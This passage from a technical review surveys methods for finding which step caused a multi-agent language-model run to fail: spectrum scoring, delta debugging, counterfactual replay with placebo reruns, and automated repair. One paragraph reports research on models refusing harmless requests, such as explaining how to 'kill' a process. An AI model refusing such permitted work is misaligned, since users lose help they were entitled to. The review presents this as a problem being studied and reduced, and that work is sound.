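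FAMAS's action accuracy also differs somewhat from step accuracy. One group can contain several steps, such as the two poor searches at steps 3 and 21, and naming the group appears to count as correct whichever step the experts labelled. This makes the task easier on repetitive runs. Ge and colleagues also report at most 65 steps in Magentic-One's runs, half the maximum of 130 in the original dataset, so they may have merged some steps before scoring.

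FAMAS also requires knowing which reruns succeeded, so it is fairer to compare it with judges that are given the right answer. On Captain-Agent's short runs, FAMAS does slightly worse than always naming the second step (26.0%) and far worse than GPT-5 with binary search (47.1%). On Magentic-One's runs, its 41.4% is higher than every other published result discussed so far, though the easier scoring may explain part of that lead.

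A diagnosis takes 105 minutes on average, almost all of it spent rerunning the system and processing the logs. The total is 38 minutes for Captain-Agent and 248 minutes for Magentic-One, where reruns take 136 minutes, rewriting logs as triples takes 103 and grouping takes 9. Using fewer reruns reduces accuracy somewhat. With random samples of five reruns, FAMAS correctly identified 46 faulty actions on average, compared with 54 using all 20, so a developer could skip three quarters of the reruns and keep 85% of the correct diagnoses.

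### Objections from work on coding agents

In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) raise two objections to using FAMAS on agents that repair software. First, one run costs nearly a dollar, so 20 reruns would cost close to 20 dollars per failure. Second, FAMAS compares actions and results but leaves out the agent's written reasoning. An agent may edit the same function in two runs, once because it understood the bug report and once because it misread it, and the misreading is the error a developer wants to find.

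The TrajAudit paper tested a scaled-down version of FAMAS on 102 failures of single coding agents, with runs averaging 52 steps. Each case had at least three runs in total, including successful ones where they existed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the suspiciousness ranking to help it choose the faulty step. This version found the faulty step in 30.4% of cases, compared with 24.5% when the same model read the whole log. TrajAudit, the paper's own agent, opens parts of the log as needed and found the faulty step in 52.0% of cases.

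In the experiment, adding a small set of runs improved on a plain judge only slightly on coding tasks. This does not show how the original FAMAS would perform on these tasks, because Wang and colleagues used far fewer runs than the original and let a language model overrule the ranking. The rankings were also little help in explaining failures. Explanations based on them matched the experts' in 28.4% of cases, compared with 42.4% for the model that read the whole log.

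### Finding faults in an agent's written instructions

The FAMAS researchers later worked on locating faults in skills, the packages of instructions, scripts and reference documents that agents often use for one kind of task. Rerunning many tasks is easier to justify here because a fault in a skill can affect every run that uses it. *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces SkillMorph, which scores actions across many tasks and traces the most suspicious ones back to the passages in the skills that may have prompted them.

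SkillMorph's score uses the Ochiai formula with three changes. Agents often correct their own mistakes, so a successful run can contain the same error that ruins another. A language model therefore examines the steps around each action in successful runs, and if the action introduced an error, SkillMorph counts it as evidence of failure. SkillMorph also compares each count with the count before the last revision of the skill. If an action occurred in three failed runs before the revision and in one after it, SkillMorph multiplies the new count by 0.67, because the revision may already be working. Finally, it adds the counts from all tasks, so that problems that recur across tasks rank above those specific to one.

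The program passes the ten most suspicious actions to an agent that searches the skills for passages to change. In one case, an agent could not see the data it had just imported because it had opened a second connection to a temporary database. SkillMorph traced the failure to a reference document with no rule about sharing connections, and the revised skill also worked on an unseen task.

On 490 software tasks that the program had not used to revise the skill being tested, the share of successful attempts rose from 75.4% to 92.2%. The best competing method reached 89.4%. On 15 harder tasks, which involved writing programs for AI chips, the share rose from 66.7% to 93.3%.

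As with AgenTracer's feedback, these gains are only weak evidence of correct diagnoses, because no test replaced the suspicious actions with randomly chosen ones. A test with shorter lists suggests that the single highest-scoring action is a poor guide. When SkillMorph revised the software skills using only that action, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose only from 68.0% to 69.4%, compared with 88.4% when it used the ten highest-scoring actions.

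### Why an association is not yet a cause

A high score shows that an action and failure tend to occur together in a set of runs, but a developer diagnosing one run needs to know whether that run would have succeeded without the action. In the ten-run example, the analyst mixed currencies in six runs, and five of them failed. One of the other four also failed. At that rate, one or two of the six would have failed even if the analyst had converted the dollars, and the counts do not show which.

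The failures can also have different causes. Together, A and C occur seven times in six failed runs, so at least one run contains both. Correcting the analyst's sum in that run would still leave a figure from the wrong year in the total. If all six runs contain A or C, one contains C but not A, and the action with the highest Ochiai score did not occur in that run.

Some actions score highly because they are consequences of failure. An agent whose search has gone wrong may repeat it, apologise or open irrelevant files, all of which happen less often in successful runs. FAMAS's repetition factor raises the scores of such symptoms further. Rerunning the same task rules out differences between tasks as a common cause of the action and the failure, but an outside event, such as a website being down during some of the reruns, can still cause both.

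Cleve and Zeller (2000) conclude in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* that analysing recorded runs can rule out a cause, but only a test can establish one. They describe a method for running such tests systematically.

### Delta debugging

Delta debugging reduces whatever triggered a failure to a small set of elements that still triggers it. In one of Cleve and Zeller's examples, the Mozilla browser crashed when printing a web page. The method took 39 tests to reduce a recording of 95 user actions to three that were enough to cause the crash, and another 57 tests to cut the page from 896 lines to one.

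The standard algorithm, ddmin, starts with a set of elements that produces the failure and works as follows.

1. Split the set into two parts and test each part alone. If one part still produces the failure, discard the rest and start again with that part.
2. If neither does, remove each part in turn and test what remains. If the failure still occurs, keep the smaller set and continue with one part fewer, but at least two.
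3. If no removal preserves the failure, double the number of parts and repeat the tests. Stop when every part is a single element and removing any one of them makes the failure disappear.

Suppose the revenue system always works without its eight lines of shared instructions and always fails with them. Under line 3, agents must report figures exactly as they appear in the source, and under line 6, they must not change another agent's figures. The analyst converts the dollars if only line 3 is included, and the searcher converts them if only line 6 is. With both lines, no agent converts them, and the system fails.

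| Current lines | Parts | Result of the tests | Lines kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 2 | Neither half fails alone | 1–8 |
| 1–8 | 4 | The system still fails without lines 1–2 | 3–8 |
| 3–8 | 3 | It still fails without lines 7–8 | 3–6 |
| 3–6 | 2 | Neither half fails alone | 3–6 |
| 3–6 | 4 | It still fails without line 4 | 3, 5, 6 |
| 3, 5, 6 | 3 | It still fails without line 5 | 3, 6 |
| 3, 6 | 2 | Neither line fails alone | 3, 6 |

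This search tests 16 different combinations of lines. In the worst case, $n$ elements require $n^2+3n$ tests, or 88 for eight lines. The result is 1-minimal, meaning removing any single remaining element makes the failure disappear. A smaller set may still cause the failure, because the algorithm does not try removing every combination of elements.

### A test that gives the same result twice

The example assumed that the system always fails when both lines are present and always works otherwise, but agents are rarely so consistent. If the revenue system succeeds in only 60% of attempts even with harmless instructions, the first two tests in the table would both give the correct result only 36% of the time ($0.6^2$). One accidental failure would make ddmin discard the half that contains line 3 or line 6, and ddmin could not recover that line later.

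Repeating every test reduces this risk but takes much longer. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, studied this problem in simulations of a lift system and a robot, where the same input does not always produce the same failure. They found full repetition too slow for long simulations, so the faster versions of their method try reductions provisionally and repeat tests only when necessary. The shortened inputs often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, probably because they left out events that added randomness.

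Testing agents could take even longer. If a developer ran each of the 16 tests 20 times on a system as slow as Magentic-One was in the FAMAS experiments, the 320 runs would take about 36 hours.

Tests of a single prompt take much less computation. In *DDOR*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ddmin to find why language models refuse harmless requests. Their program removes whole sentences first and then single words, while a second model checks whether each shortened prompt still leads to a refusal. They turned off random sampling to make the answers more repeatable. For "How do I kill a python process running in the background?", the program isolated the word "kill", and the model answered after another model replaced it with "terminate". Across six models, rewriting only the isolated words removed an average of 69% of the unnecessary refusals.

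Zhou and colleagues warn that such a fragment is enough to trigger a refusal but may not be the only cause, since different parts of a prompt can trigger one for different reasons. This breaks an assumption listed in *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025), that a failure comes from one subset and not independently from two separate ones. Another assumption is that if a set does not cause the failure, no smaller set within it does. Instructions can easily violate this, because one line may cancel the effect of another.

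### Steps that cannot be removed separately

Deleting a step from a run usually makes the rest meaningless, whereas a developer can delete a line of instructions and leave the others intact. For example, the analyst can't contribute anything without the searcher's report. The system will then probably fail in a new way, which does little to explain the original failure.

Cleve and Zeller searched for the faulty change in a 178,000-line update to a debugger. They split the update into 8,721 changes, but most combinations did not produce a working program, so most tests had no usable result. The search took 470 tests of about three minutes each. Grouping changes that affected the same function reduced this to 97 tests. A developer comparing agent runs could similarly treat a tool request and its result, or a whole subtask, as one unit.

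They also applied ddmin to the execution of a small program by making a debugger skip individual statements, which is the closest parallel to removing steps from a trajectory. It needed 176 tests for an 11-line program. It worked because the computer can skip one statement and still execute the next exactly as written, whereas an agent's next message depends on the messages before it. If a developer deletes step 2 and keeps the recorded step 3, the analyst still uses figures that nobody reported. If the analyst writes step 3 again, the new run may differ from the old one for reasons unrelated to the deletion.

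Few papers therefore apply delta debugging directly to multi-agent trajectories. Most related work shortens something other than trajectories. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) uses delta debugging to cut down the examples in a prompt, and *SkillReducer* (2026) uses it to shorten the descriptions an agent uses to choose its skills. *TRIM* (2026) removes unnecessary code from coding agents' patches and uses delta debugging as a baseline. FALAT, from Rafi and colleagues, has the closest aim, but it finds candidate steps by following dependencies rather than by deleting steps.

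Cleve and Zeller point out that when every element depends on all the earlier ones, the only combinations worth testing are prefixes of the sequence, and ddmin becomes a binary search. Most agent runs come close to this case. A developer can keep the first three steps, or change the third, and let the system continue from there, but cannot remove the third step and keep the later ones as recorded.

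## Replaying a failed run with one step changed

A developer can test a suspected step by restoring the run to the moment before it, changing that step and letting the system finish again. This procedure, called counterfactual replay, shows what the system does after the change, which a judge reading the log can only guess. However, a restarted system often behaves differently even without a change. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) restarted 54 successful runs three times each with the model's temperature at zero, and 39 failed at least once. The developer therefore has to measure how often the outcome changes by chance.

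### The procedure on one run

At step 3 of the six-step revenue run, the searcher had the right table but summarised it as "Germany 40, America 47", taking the American figure from the wrong year. A developer who suspects this summary would do the following.

1. Restore the system to its state just before step 3. This state includes the messages each agent has received, the files and databases, any open web sessions and the position of any random-number generator.
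2. Replace the suspected action. Here the searcher opens the table a second time instead of writing the summary.
3. Let the system continue with its usual models, prompts and settings. The searcher now writes a new summary, the analyst a new sum, and so on.
4. Grade the answer, then repeat the whole procedure, for example 20 times.
5. Restore the same state another 20 times but keep the original summary. These are the placebo reruns.

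Suppose 9 of the 20 changed replays and 3 of the 20 placebo reruns end with the right answer, 90 million. The 3 placebo reruns succeed because the checker happened to compare the sum with the table. The change raised the success rate by 0.30, from 0.15 to 0.45.

### What to change and what to keep

The developer can delete the suspected step, correct it or have the agent take it again. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) uses a measure that corresponds to deletion, defining an event's contribution as how much the result worsens without it. Deletion suits only steps that nothing else depends on, such as the searcher's remark about the number of employees.

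*CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step with a corrected version, reruns the later ones and looks for small changes that turn failure into success. This can expose a mistake that the agent makes every time, but if the replacement is also wrong, the run still fails and the test misses the faulty step.

Resampling has the agent choose again from the same information, so nobody has to know the right action. But like a drop in prefix value, it misses mistakes that the agent nearly always makes.

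Later steps usually have to adapt to the change. If the developer corrects the summary but keeps the analyst's recorded "87 million", the run will still fail. Keeping later inputs fixed makes more sense in a conversation. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a model's past answers and then replays the user's recorded messages. This isolates the answer's effect on the model, although a real user might have responded differently. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) edits only the information a model sees at one decision and compares sampled decisions with and without the edit. This avoids full reruns and the unrelated changes that occur in them, but a changed decision does not prove that the run would have succeeded.

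A replay can reuse recorded tool results or call the tools again. SymTrace, a program by Luan and colleagues, restarts the system and returns the recorded result of every model and tool call before the chosen step. It stops if a request differs from the record. From the chosen step on, all calls are live. In tests on 536 failures of three multi-agent systems, replays with no change reproduced the same failure in 80.8% of attempts, compared with 68.0% for complete restarts, as judged by a language model. The gain was about 10 percentage points when the program reused two or three recorded events and 26 points when it reused nine or more.

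Recorded results exist only for requests the original run made, so they cannot cover everything after the change. If the searcher now opens a different page, the program needs either the live page or a saved copy of the whole site.

### How many replays are enough

If the change at step 3 had no effect, the 12 successes among the 40 reruns would fall into the two groups by chance. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that nine or more of them would fall among the changed replays:

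$$p = \sum_{x=9}^{12} \frac{\binom{20}{x}\binom{20}{12-x}}{\binom{40}{12}} \approx 0.04.$$

This p-value is one-sided, which is appropriate if the developer predicted an improvement beforehand. The two-sided value is 0.08. The size of the effect is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.53. If the true success rates were 45% and 15%, a developer would need about 35 replays of each kind to have an 80% chance of a one-sided p-value below 0.05.

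If a replay succeeds once after a step is changed, that is only weak evidence that the step caused the failure. AgenTracer's labels share this weakness. At the placebo's success rate of 15%, a developer who changes ten harmless steps, one per replay, has an 80% chance of seeing at least one success ($1 - 0.85^{10}$).

Repeating each test reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If a developer tests ten harmless steps and accepts any p-value below 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm can still approach 40%. Dividing the threshold by ten corrects for this, but then the changed replays must succeed 12 times out of 20 when the placebo replays succeed 3 times out of 20. It is usually better to use a judge or a dependency graph to select two or three steps and replay only those.

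At the speed of the FAMAS experiments, 40 complete reruns of Magentic-One would also take about four and a half hours. Replays that start late in the run take less time.

### Causal Agent Replay

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) turns resampling into a general method for assigning causes. It treats a run as a structural causal model, in which each variable depends on earlier ones and on chance, so one can set a variable and let those that depend on it follow. At step $k$, the agent sees a state $s_k$, consisting of its instructions, tools and the full message history. It draws an action $a_k \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_k)$, where $\pi$ is the model's usual behaviour, and the environment returns a result $o_k$. At the end, the developer's own function scores the outcome $y$ between 0 and 1.

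The program offers five interventions.

| Intervention | What happens at step $k$ |
|---|---|
| Resample | The agent chooses its action again |
| Set the action | The developer chooses the action |
| Set the observation | The developer replaces the tool's result |
| Edit the context | The developer changes the history the agent sees |
| Change the policy | A different model takes over from this step |

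To find the step responsible for the failure, the program takes each step in turn, keeps the earlier steps as recorded, resamples that step and lets the system continue several times. It reports the step's effect as the resulting change in the probability of failure, with a confidence interval.

Resampling a step also gives every later step another chance, so harmless early steps can have large effects. The original revenue run, in which the analyst added euros to dollars, shows the problem. Using the chances of success assumed for it earlier, resampling would give these results:

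| Step resampled | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1: planner omits the currency | 60% |
| 2: searcher reports both figures correctly | 45% |
| 3: analyst adds euros to dollars | 45% |
| 4: checker approves | 5% |

The searcher made no mistake, but resampling its step also makes the analyst redo the sum. Shah therefore uses a point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval excluding zero. Resampling after that step no longer rescues the run.

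The step the rule selects can depend on the number of replays. With 20 replays from step 4, the revenue system would succeed about once, too rarely to rule out an effect of zero, so the rule would select the analyst. With 200, it would succeed about ten times, and the rule would select the checker. A minimum effect size, such as the 0.15 threshold in Shen and colleagues' point of no return, would prevent this shift. The rule also favours late steps by design, so it will often disagree with labels that mark the earliest decisive error.

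When a failure needs two mistakes, no single step deserves all the credit. Shah divides it with Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over all the orders in which one could add the steps. Let $v(S)$ be the probability of failure when the program keeps the steps in $S$ as recorded and resamples the others. In Shah's test, a three-step model fails only if steps 1 and 2 both go wrong. The published total of 0.91 implies that each goes wrong with probability 0.3 when resampled, so the value for step 1 should be

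$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)) + (v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\}))\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.30 - 0.09) + (1 - 0.30)\big] = 0.455.$$

By symmetry, step 2 should have the same value. The program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for steps 1 and 2, and nearly zero for the irrelevant third step. Resampling one step at a time would instead give 0.91 for step 1 and 0.70 for step 2. The value for step 1 is higher because resampling it means step 2 is resampled too. The two values add up to 1.61, far more than the total effect.

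Shah tested the method only on synthetic models, this one and another in which the middle of three steps decides the outcome. The tests show that the calculations work when the causal structure is simple and known, but not that the program finds the cause of a real agent's failure. In a real run, keeping step 3 while resampling step 2 can also produce steps that do not fit together, as in delta debugging. Shapley values also require many runs. For a 30-step log, 20 random orders with five replays of each combination would take 3,100 runs.

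### ReplayRCA and its paired placebos

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use replay to score models that diagnose failures. A model reads a failed run and must name one step and one replacement action. The program restores the run, executes the replacement and lets the original agent continue five times. It also continues five times from the same step with the original action. If $Y_j(t,a)$ is 1 when continuation $j$ succeeds after action $a$ at step $t$, the score is

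$$\hat\rho(t, a') = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a_t),$$

where $a'$ is the replacement and $a_t$ the original action. No human label enters the score.

The runs take place in OpsWorld, a simulated office of an online shop where single agents issue refunds, handle product recalls and correct stock records. The simulation is deterministic, and before changing anything, the program checks that every recorded observation reappears exactly.

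In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the grader found only that an email was missing or incomplete. The 13 models proposed four different kinds of change.

| Step | Replacement | Successes after the change | Successes with the placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | Send a better email (nine models) | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 34 | Look up one of the orders (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
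| 34 | Look up a different order (one model) | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 42 | Raise a refund from €2.66 to €12.26 (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The last row shows why the placebo has to start from the same step. If the agent restarts at step 42 with its original refund, it writes a new email, which is often complete. The grader had found nothing wrong with the refunds, so the proposed change probably introduced a new error. Five replays are a small sample for judging one case. Five successes against one give a one-sided p-value of 0.02, but four against one give 0.10.

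Averages over all 62 failures are more reliable. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the agents' success rate by 51.3 points, and the weakest, Claude Haiku 5.5, by 32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is weak evidence that one model is better than another. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Haiku's gain rose to 47.4 points when Canale and Soulis raised its setting. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

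Without placebos, the scores would have been too high, because the agents succeeded in 27.7% of continuations even when the program chose steps at random and kept the original action.

Agreement among models on a step is also a poor substitute for testing it. GPT-6 Astra chose the step most popular among the other models in 87% of failures, more often than any competitor, but it ranked eighth in repairs. Always choosing the last step does well on some labelled benchmarks but did poorly here. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it could change any step and 28.1 when it had to change the last one.

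Canale and Soulis caution that an effective change does not identify the root cause. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40, changing either step can make the replay succeed. Their score accepts either step, but a developer who wants to prevent future wrong refunds would rather know about step 5.

They also tested whether models that explain failures well can prevent them. A supervising model saw each irreversible action before the agent took it and could replace one action per run, without knowing how the run would end. GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell to 30.6 points on the same failures, while three other models showed no clear difference between explaining failures and preventing them.

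The results apply only to failures that recur. Canale and Soulis started with 124 failures and had the agent try each task twice more. They kept the 62 that recurred at least once and that the agent rarely recovered from when restarted. A stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, produced three recurring failures in 210 attempts, and its placebo reruns succeeded 60–80% of the time. For such an agent, many failures may be due to chance, and changing a single step can't explain them.

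The whole study, including pilots, used 6,258 continuations and 66,074 model calls, with 822 million input tokens and 141 million output tokens. The agent made only about six calls per continuation on average, partly because the models tended to choose late steps. Scoring one diagnosis took ten continuations, or about 63 calls.

### Whether the restored run matches the original

A replay can be wrong even before anyone changes a step if the replay program restores the system incompletely. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in an environment whose tools fail at random. They replaced the agent with a fixed program so that no language model could add variation, then saved 24 states and restored five copies of each. The copies agreed with one another in all 24 cases, but they diverged from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the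 time.

The snapshots had left out the position of the random-number generator, so all five copies continued from the same wrong place. Saving that position removed every difference from the original run. Comparing the copies with each other would not have revealed the error, and neither would comparing final grades, which stayed the same because the program kept retrying failed tools. The experiment does not show how much such an error would affect a real agent.

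Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, studied 71 old failures from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps. They reran the agents' recorded code for each failure without a language model, twice under the original declared settings and twice with the random-number generator reset before every action. The table shows how many failures matched the record both times under each setup.

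| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset before each action |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and grader's verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 |

Most of the gap in the first row came from harmless differences in text, such as the expiry times in login tokens. But four runs under the declared settings ended with different data in the simulated phone app, even though their printed output and verdicts matched.

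Passing the strictest check did not guarantee a complete restoration either. In one run that passed under both settings, sending the same password-reset request afterward produced the same response but different database records, because the random-number generator was at a different position in each version. The run also had a hidden difference in its login tokens. With the generator reset, repeated logins had produced the same token, so logging out with it also blocked a later request. Under the declared settings, the tokens differed and the later request went through.

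Strict checks can also bias which failures developers study. Under the declared settings, all 41 runs with at most one login passed the strictest check, but only one of the 30 runs with repeated logins did. A developer who replayed only runs that passed would learn almost nothing about tasks that need several logins. Liu and Lu studied one old version of one benchmark, and no live agent continued the runs, so these rates may not apply elsewhere.

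### A proposed reporting standard

In November 2026, Pakhomov and Nijkamp proposed a standard for claims that an agent failed because of something in its history. Researchers would freeze the run partway through, change only the part of the history that the explanation names, and let the same agent continue. For example, they could correct an earlier error in the messages, attribute the same words to a different speaker, substitute harmless text of the same length, or insert an error that never occurred. A method that predicts causes without replay could also qualify if its developers had validated it against such experiments.

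The standard also calls for a replay certificate, which is the measured rate at which restored runs agree with the original when nothing is edited. Agreement must be exact to support a claim about one exact sequence of events, but similar success rates are enough for a claim about success rates. Researchers have to establish that similarity through repeated runs, with a margin set in advance.

Exact replay may be impossible with commercial models. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a model hosted by another company, and none of the four comparable pairs of replies matched. A model on a server they controlled reproduced all 34 of its calls. Four pairs is a very small sample, but Shah also treats exact replay as unreliable on hosted models and recommends reporting how often a replay produces the same action.

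Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that Causal Agent Replay has published no such rate, and they found none in the other replay methods they reviewed. ReplayRCA, which they do not discuss, comes closer because it verifies every recorded observation and includes placebos, but it does so in a simulation designed so that its state can be restored. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's own experiments do not apply the full standard, and they have not yet run the larger study they designed to do so. The resources needed to meet the standard on a live system are therefore unknown.

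The standard is reasonable for verdicts, but triage rarely needs an executed test.

### Misleading comparisons

Websites and other services change between the original run and the replay. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, a Wikipedia service that had worked in the original run refused the request because it had received too many. If this happens in both the changed replays and the placebo reruns, all of them fail and a real mistake looks harmless. Model updates can also distort the comparison, so a developer should alternate the two kinds of rerun instead of comparing today's changed replays with last month's placebos.

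Restoring an agent's message history does not undo an email it has sent or a refund it has paid. If only the history is corrected, the agent reads that it paid the right amount while the customer's account shows the wrong one. Shah's demonstrations avoid this problem by using simulated tools, and a company would likewise need a test copy of its systems.

A replay can also succeed for the wrong reason. One task in Luan and colleagues' study was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The system never obtained the weather records, but in one complete rerun it guessed 30% from general patterns, and the grader accepted the answer. Enough placebo reruns will show how common such lucky successes are.

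They don't protect against a replacement that contains new information. If the developer replaces the searcher's summary with "Germany 40, America 50", the analyst gets figures the developer has already checked, and nearly every replay will succeed. The same figures might also have rescued the run if supplied at step 5 or 6. ReplayRCA limits the new information by discarding explanatory text and shortening emails, but the subject line of Grok 4.7's replacement email still contained an amount, €259.40. A useful control is to supply the same information at a different step. REFLECT, one of the methods that Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed, includes reruns with the repair at a wrong step. If those reruns succeed just as often, the information explains the improvement, and the suspected step may have been no worse than the others.

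## Repairing the suspected step to test the diagnosis

A diagnosis usually implies a correction. If the searcher took a figure from the wrong year, it should read the table again. A developer can make that correction in the failed run and see whether the task now succeeds, without needing a human label. This is done in the same way as a replay, but the aim is to find a change that works, which most developers care about more than agreement with a label. A successful repair is a weaker test of the diagnosis, though, because a correction can work for reasons unrelated to the suspected mistake.

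### DoVer

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, built a program that corrects and reruns failed runs automatically.

1. A language model divides the log into trials. A trial is a plan plus the steps that carry it out, so each new plan starts a new trial. Magentic-One often replans when it gets stuck, and each attempt can fail for its own reason.
2. For each trial, the model forms a hypothesis by naming a faulty step, the responsible agent and a reason.
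3. The model turns the hypothesis into a specific edit. It can rewrite the plan, or an instruction that the orchestrator sends to another agent, but it can't give an agent a new tool.
4. The program restores the run to the chosen step, inserts the edit and lets the system continue. It does this three times.

In one task, the web-browsing agent had to find a picture that NASA published in the first week of August 2015. It scrolled through the archive and kept missing the right entry. DoVer replaced the instruction with one to search by date and keyword, and the system then found the picture and answered correctly.

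For the second stage, Ma and colleagues used a whole-log judge and numbered the steps. With the task's correct answer in the prompt, numbering alone raised GPT-4o's step accuracy on Who&When from 15.3% to 40.5% for Captain-Agent's runs and from 6.0% to 20.7% for Magentic-One's. Without the numbers, the judge named a step beyond the end of the log in 21% of cases for Captain-Agent and 14% for Magentic-One. Miscounting therefore explains much of the poor performance of earlier whole-log judges.

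DoVer also measures partial progress on GAIA tasks, for which human solutions exist. A language model condenses the human solution into at most five milestones and counts how many the run reached before and after the edit. Going from two of five milestones to three counts as 20% progress.

A hypothesis counts as confirmed if at least two of the three repeats succeed. If fewer succeed but the agents carried out the edit in at least two repeats, a gain of about one milestone partly confirms the hypothesis, and a smaller gain refutes it. All other results are inconclusive.

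| Tasks | Trials edited | Successful repeats | Progress | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench, from Who&When | 72 | 17.6% | 0% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 8.8% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 15.7% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus (mathematics) | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – | – |

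The first three sets each contain 26 failures from Magentic-One, and the fourth contains 214 from a system built on the AG2 framework. The percentages are shares of trials and repeats, not of failed tasks. On GSMPlus, DoVer generated no edit for 73 of the 214 failures, so the 49% does not mean that it turned half of them into successes.

On the GAIA tasks from Who&When, Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two methods that work from the end of the run. In one, the model criticised and rewrote the final answer. In the other, it added its criticism as a message and the agents worked for one more round. Neither method rescued any of the 26 failures. This suggests that going back to an earlier step helps, but DoVer had about 12 attempts per failure (four trials, three repeats each), while the other methods had one extra pass. Ma and colleagues also report no reruns without an edit, so the results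 do not show how many of DoVer's successes came from trying again.

The confirmed hypotheses do not settle this either. If every repeat on the Who&When tasks had the same 17.6% chance of success, at least two of three would succeed in about 8% of trials. The actual share is about twice that, so the successes cluster in certain trials. Either correct diagnoses or a few easy tasks would produce such clusters.

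### CausalFlow

DoVer tests only the steps that a model already suspects. *CausalFlow*, which works on single agents, tests every step except the last. A language model proposes three corrected versions of each step, and the program works out what would follow from each. The step's causal responsibility score is

$$\text{CRS}(s_i) = \max_{k \in \{1,2,3\}} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{the run succeeds after } s_i'^{(k)} \text{ replaces } s_i\big],$$

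which is 1 if at least one of the three replacements leads to success and 0 otherwise. A single lucky success is therefore enough for a harmless step to score 1, and the method has no placebo reruns to reveal this.

Among the successful replacements, the program selects the one that changes the step least. If $L$ is the number of tokens in the longer version, $m$ the number of positions at which the two versions match and $d$ their difference in length, then

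$$\text{minimality} = \frac{m}{L}\left(1 - \frac{d}{2L}\right).$$

If each word counts as a token, changing "Germany 40, America 47" to "Germany 40, America 50" leaves three of four words in place and scores 0.75. Adding one word at the front would shift all the others and lower the score to 0. Edit distance, which counts insertions and deletions, avoids this problem. The two measures picked the same repair for 96% of the steps compared in mathematics problems but only 58% in tasks that involved browsing.

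A high minimality score does not rule out a hint, since the change from 47 to 50 supplies the missing figure.

The table shows the share of failures that each method repaired. In Self-Refine, the model criticises and revises its own answer. In Self-Reflection, it analyses why its answer was wrong and then tries again.

| Benchmark | CausalFlow | Self-Refine | Self-Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 173 of 330 (52.4%) | 2.9% | 21.3% |
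| MBPP (short Python programs) | 201 of 488 (41.2%) | 80.3% | 56.4% |
| SealQA Hard (questions that need web search) | 32 of 146 (21.9%) | 16.7% | 17.3% |
| MedBrowseComp (medical questions that need browsing) | 149 of 335 (44.5%) | 3.8% | 6.7% |

The methods started from different failures. CausalFlow requires the agent to write its work as a series of typed steps, and on GSM8K this format lowered accuracy from 88.1% to 75.0%. The repairs brought it back to 88.1%, so a developer would have gained a diagnosis but no net improvement in accuracy. The MBPP figures are unreliable because the published 523 passes and 488 failures add up to more than the 947 tasks.

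A bigger problem is that most of these repairs never ran. On MBPP, the corrected code ran against tests, but on the other three benchmarks a language model predicted whether the changed run would succeed. (According to one passage, GSM8K runs were executed, but several others describe prediction.) In a manual check of 30 repairs from each browsing benchmark, the predictions were correct in 20 of 22 clear cases on SealQA Hard and 25 of 29 on MedBrowseComp. Adjusting for these errors lowers the repair rates to 19.9% and 38.4%, respectively.

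In CausalFlow, the model that writes the corrections also receives the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Without the answer, the share of proposals that succeeded fell from 62.6% to 41.4% on SealQA Hard and from 64.7% to 58.7% on MedBrowseComp. It did not fall on the other two benchmarks. The SealQA comparison covers only 21 runs, but it suggests that some repairs in search tasks work because they steer the agent towards a known answer. DoVer has the same weakness, since its model also receives the answer when it writes an edit.

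CausalFlow's reported precision of 68% to 84% does not resolve these doubts. The paper defines precision as the share of flagged steps for which some replacement leads to success. But the program flags a step only if a replacement leads to success, so precision would always be 100% under that definition. The published figures must measure something else, and they are not based on independent labels.

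### Comparing repairs with plain reruns

Luan and colleagues measured how many failures unguided reruns repair, the comparison that DoVer lacks. They had three systems (AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One) attempt 200 web tasks each, which produced 536 failures. They then restarted each failed task from the beginning, up to three times, without any information about what had gone wrong. These reruns repaired 6.90% of the failures.

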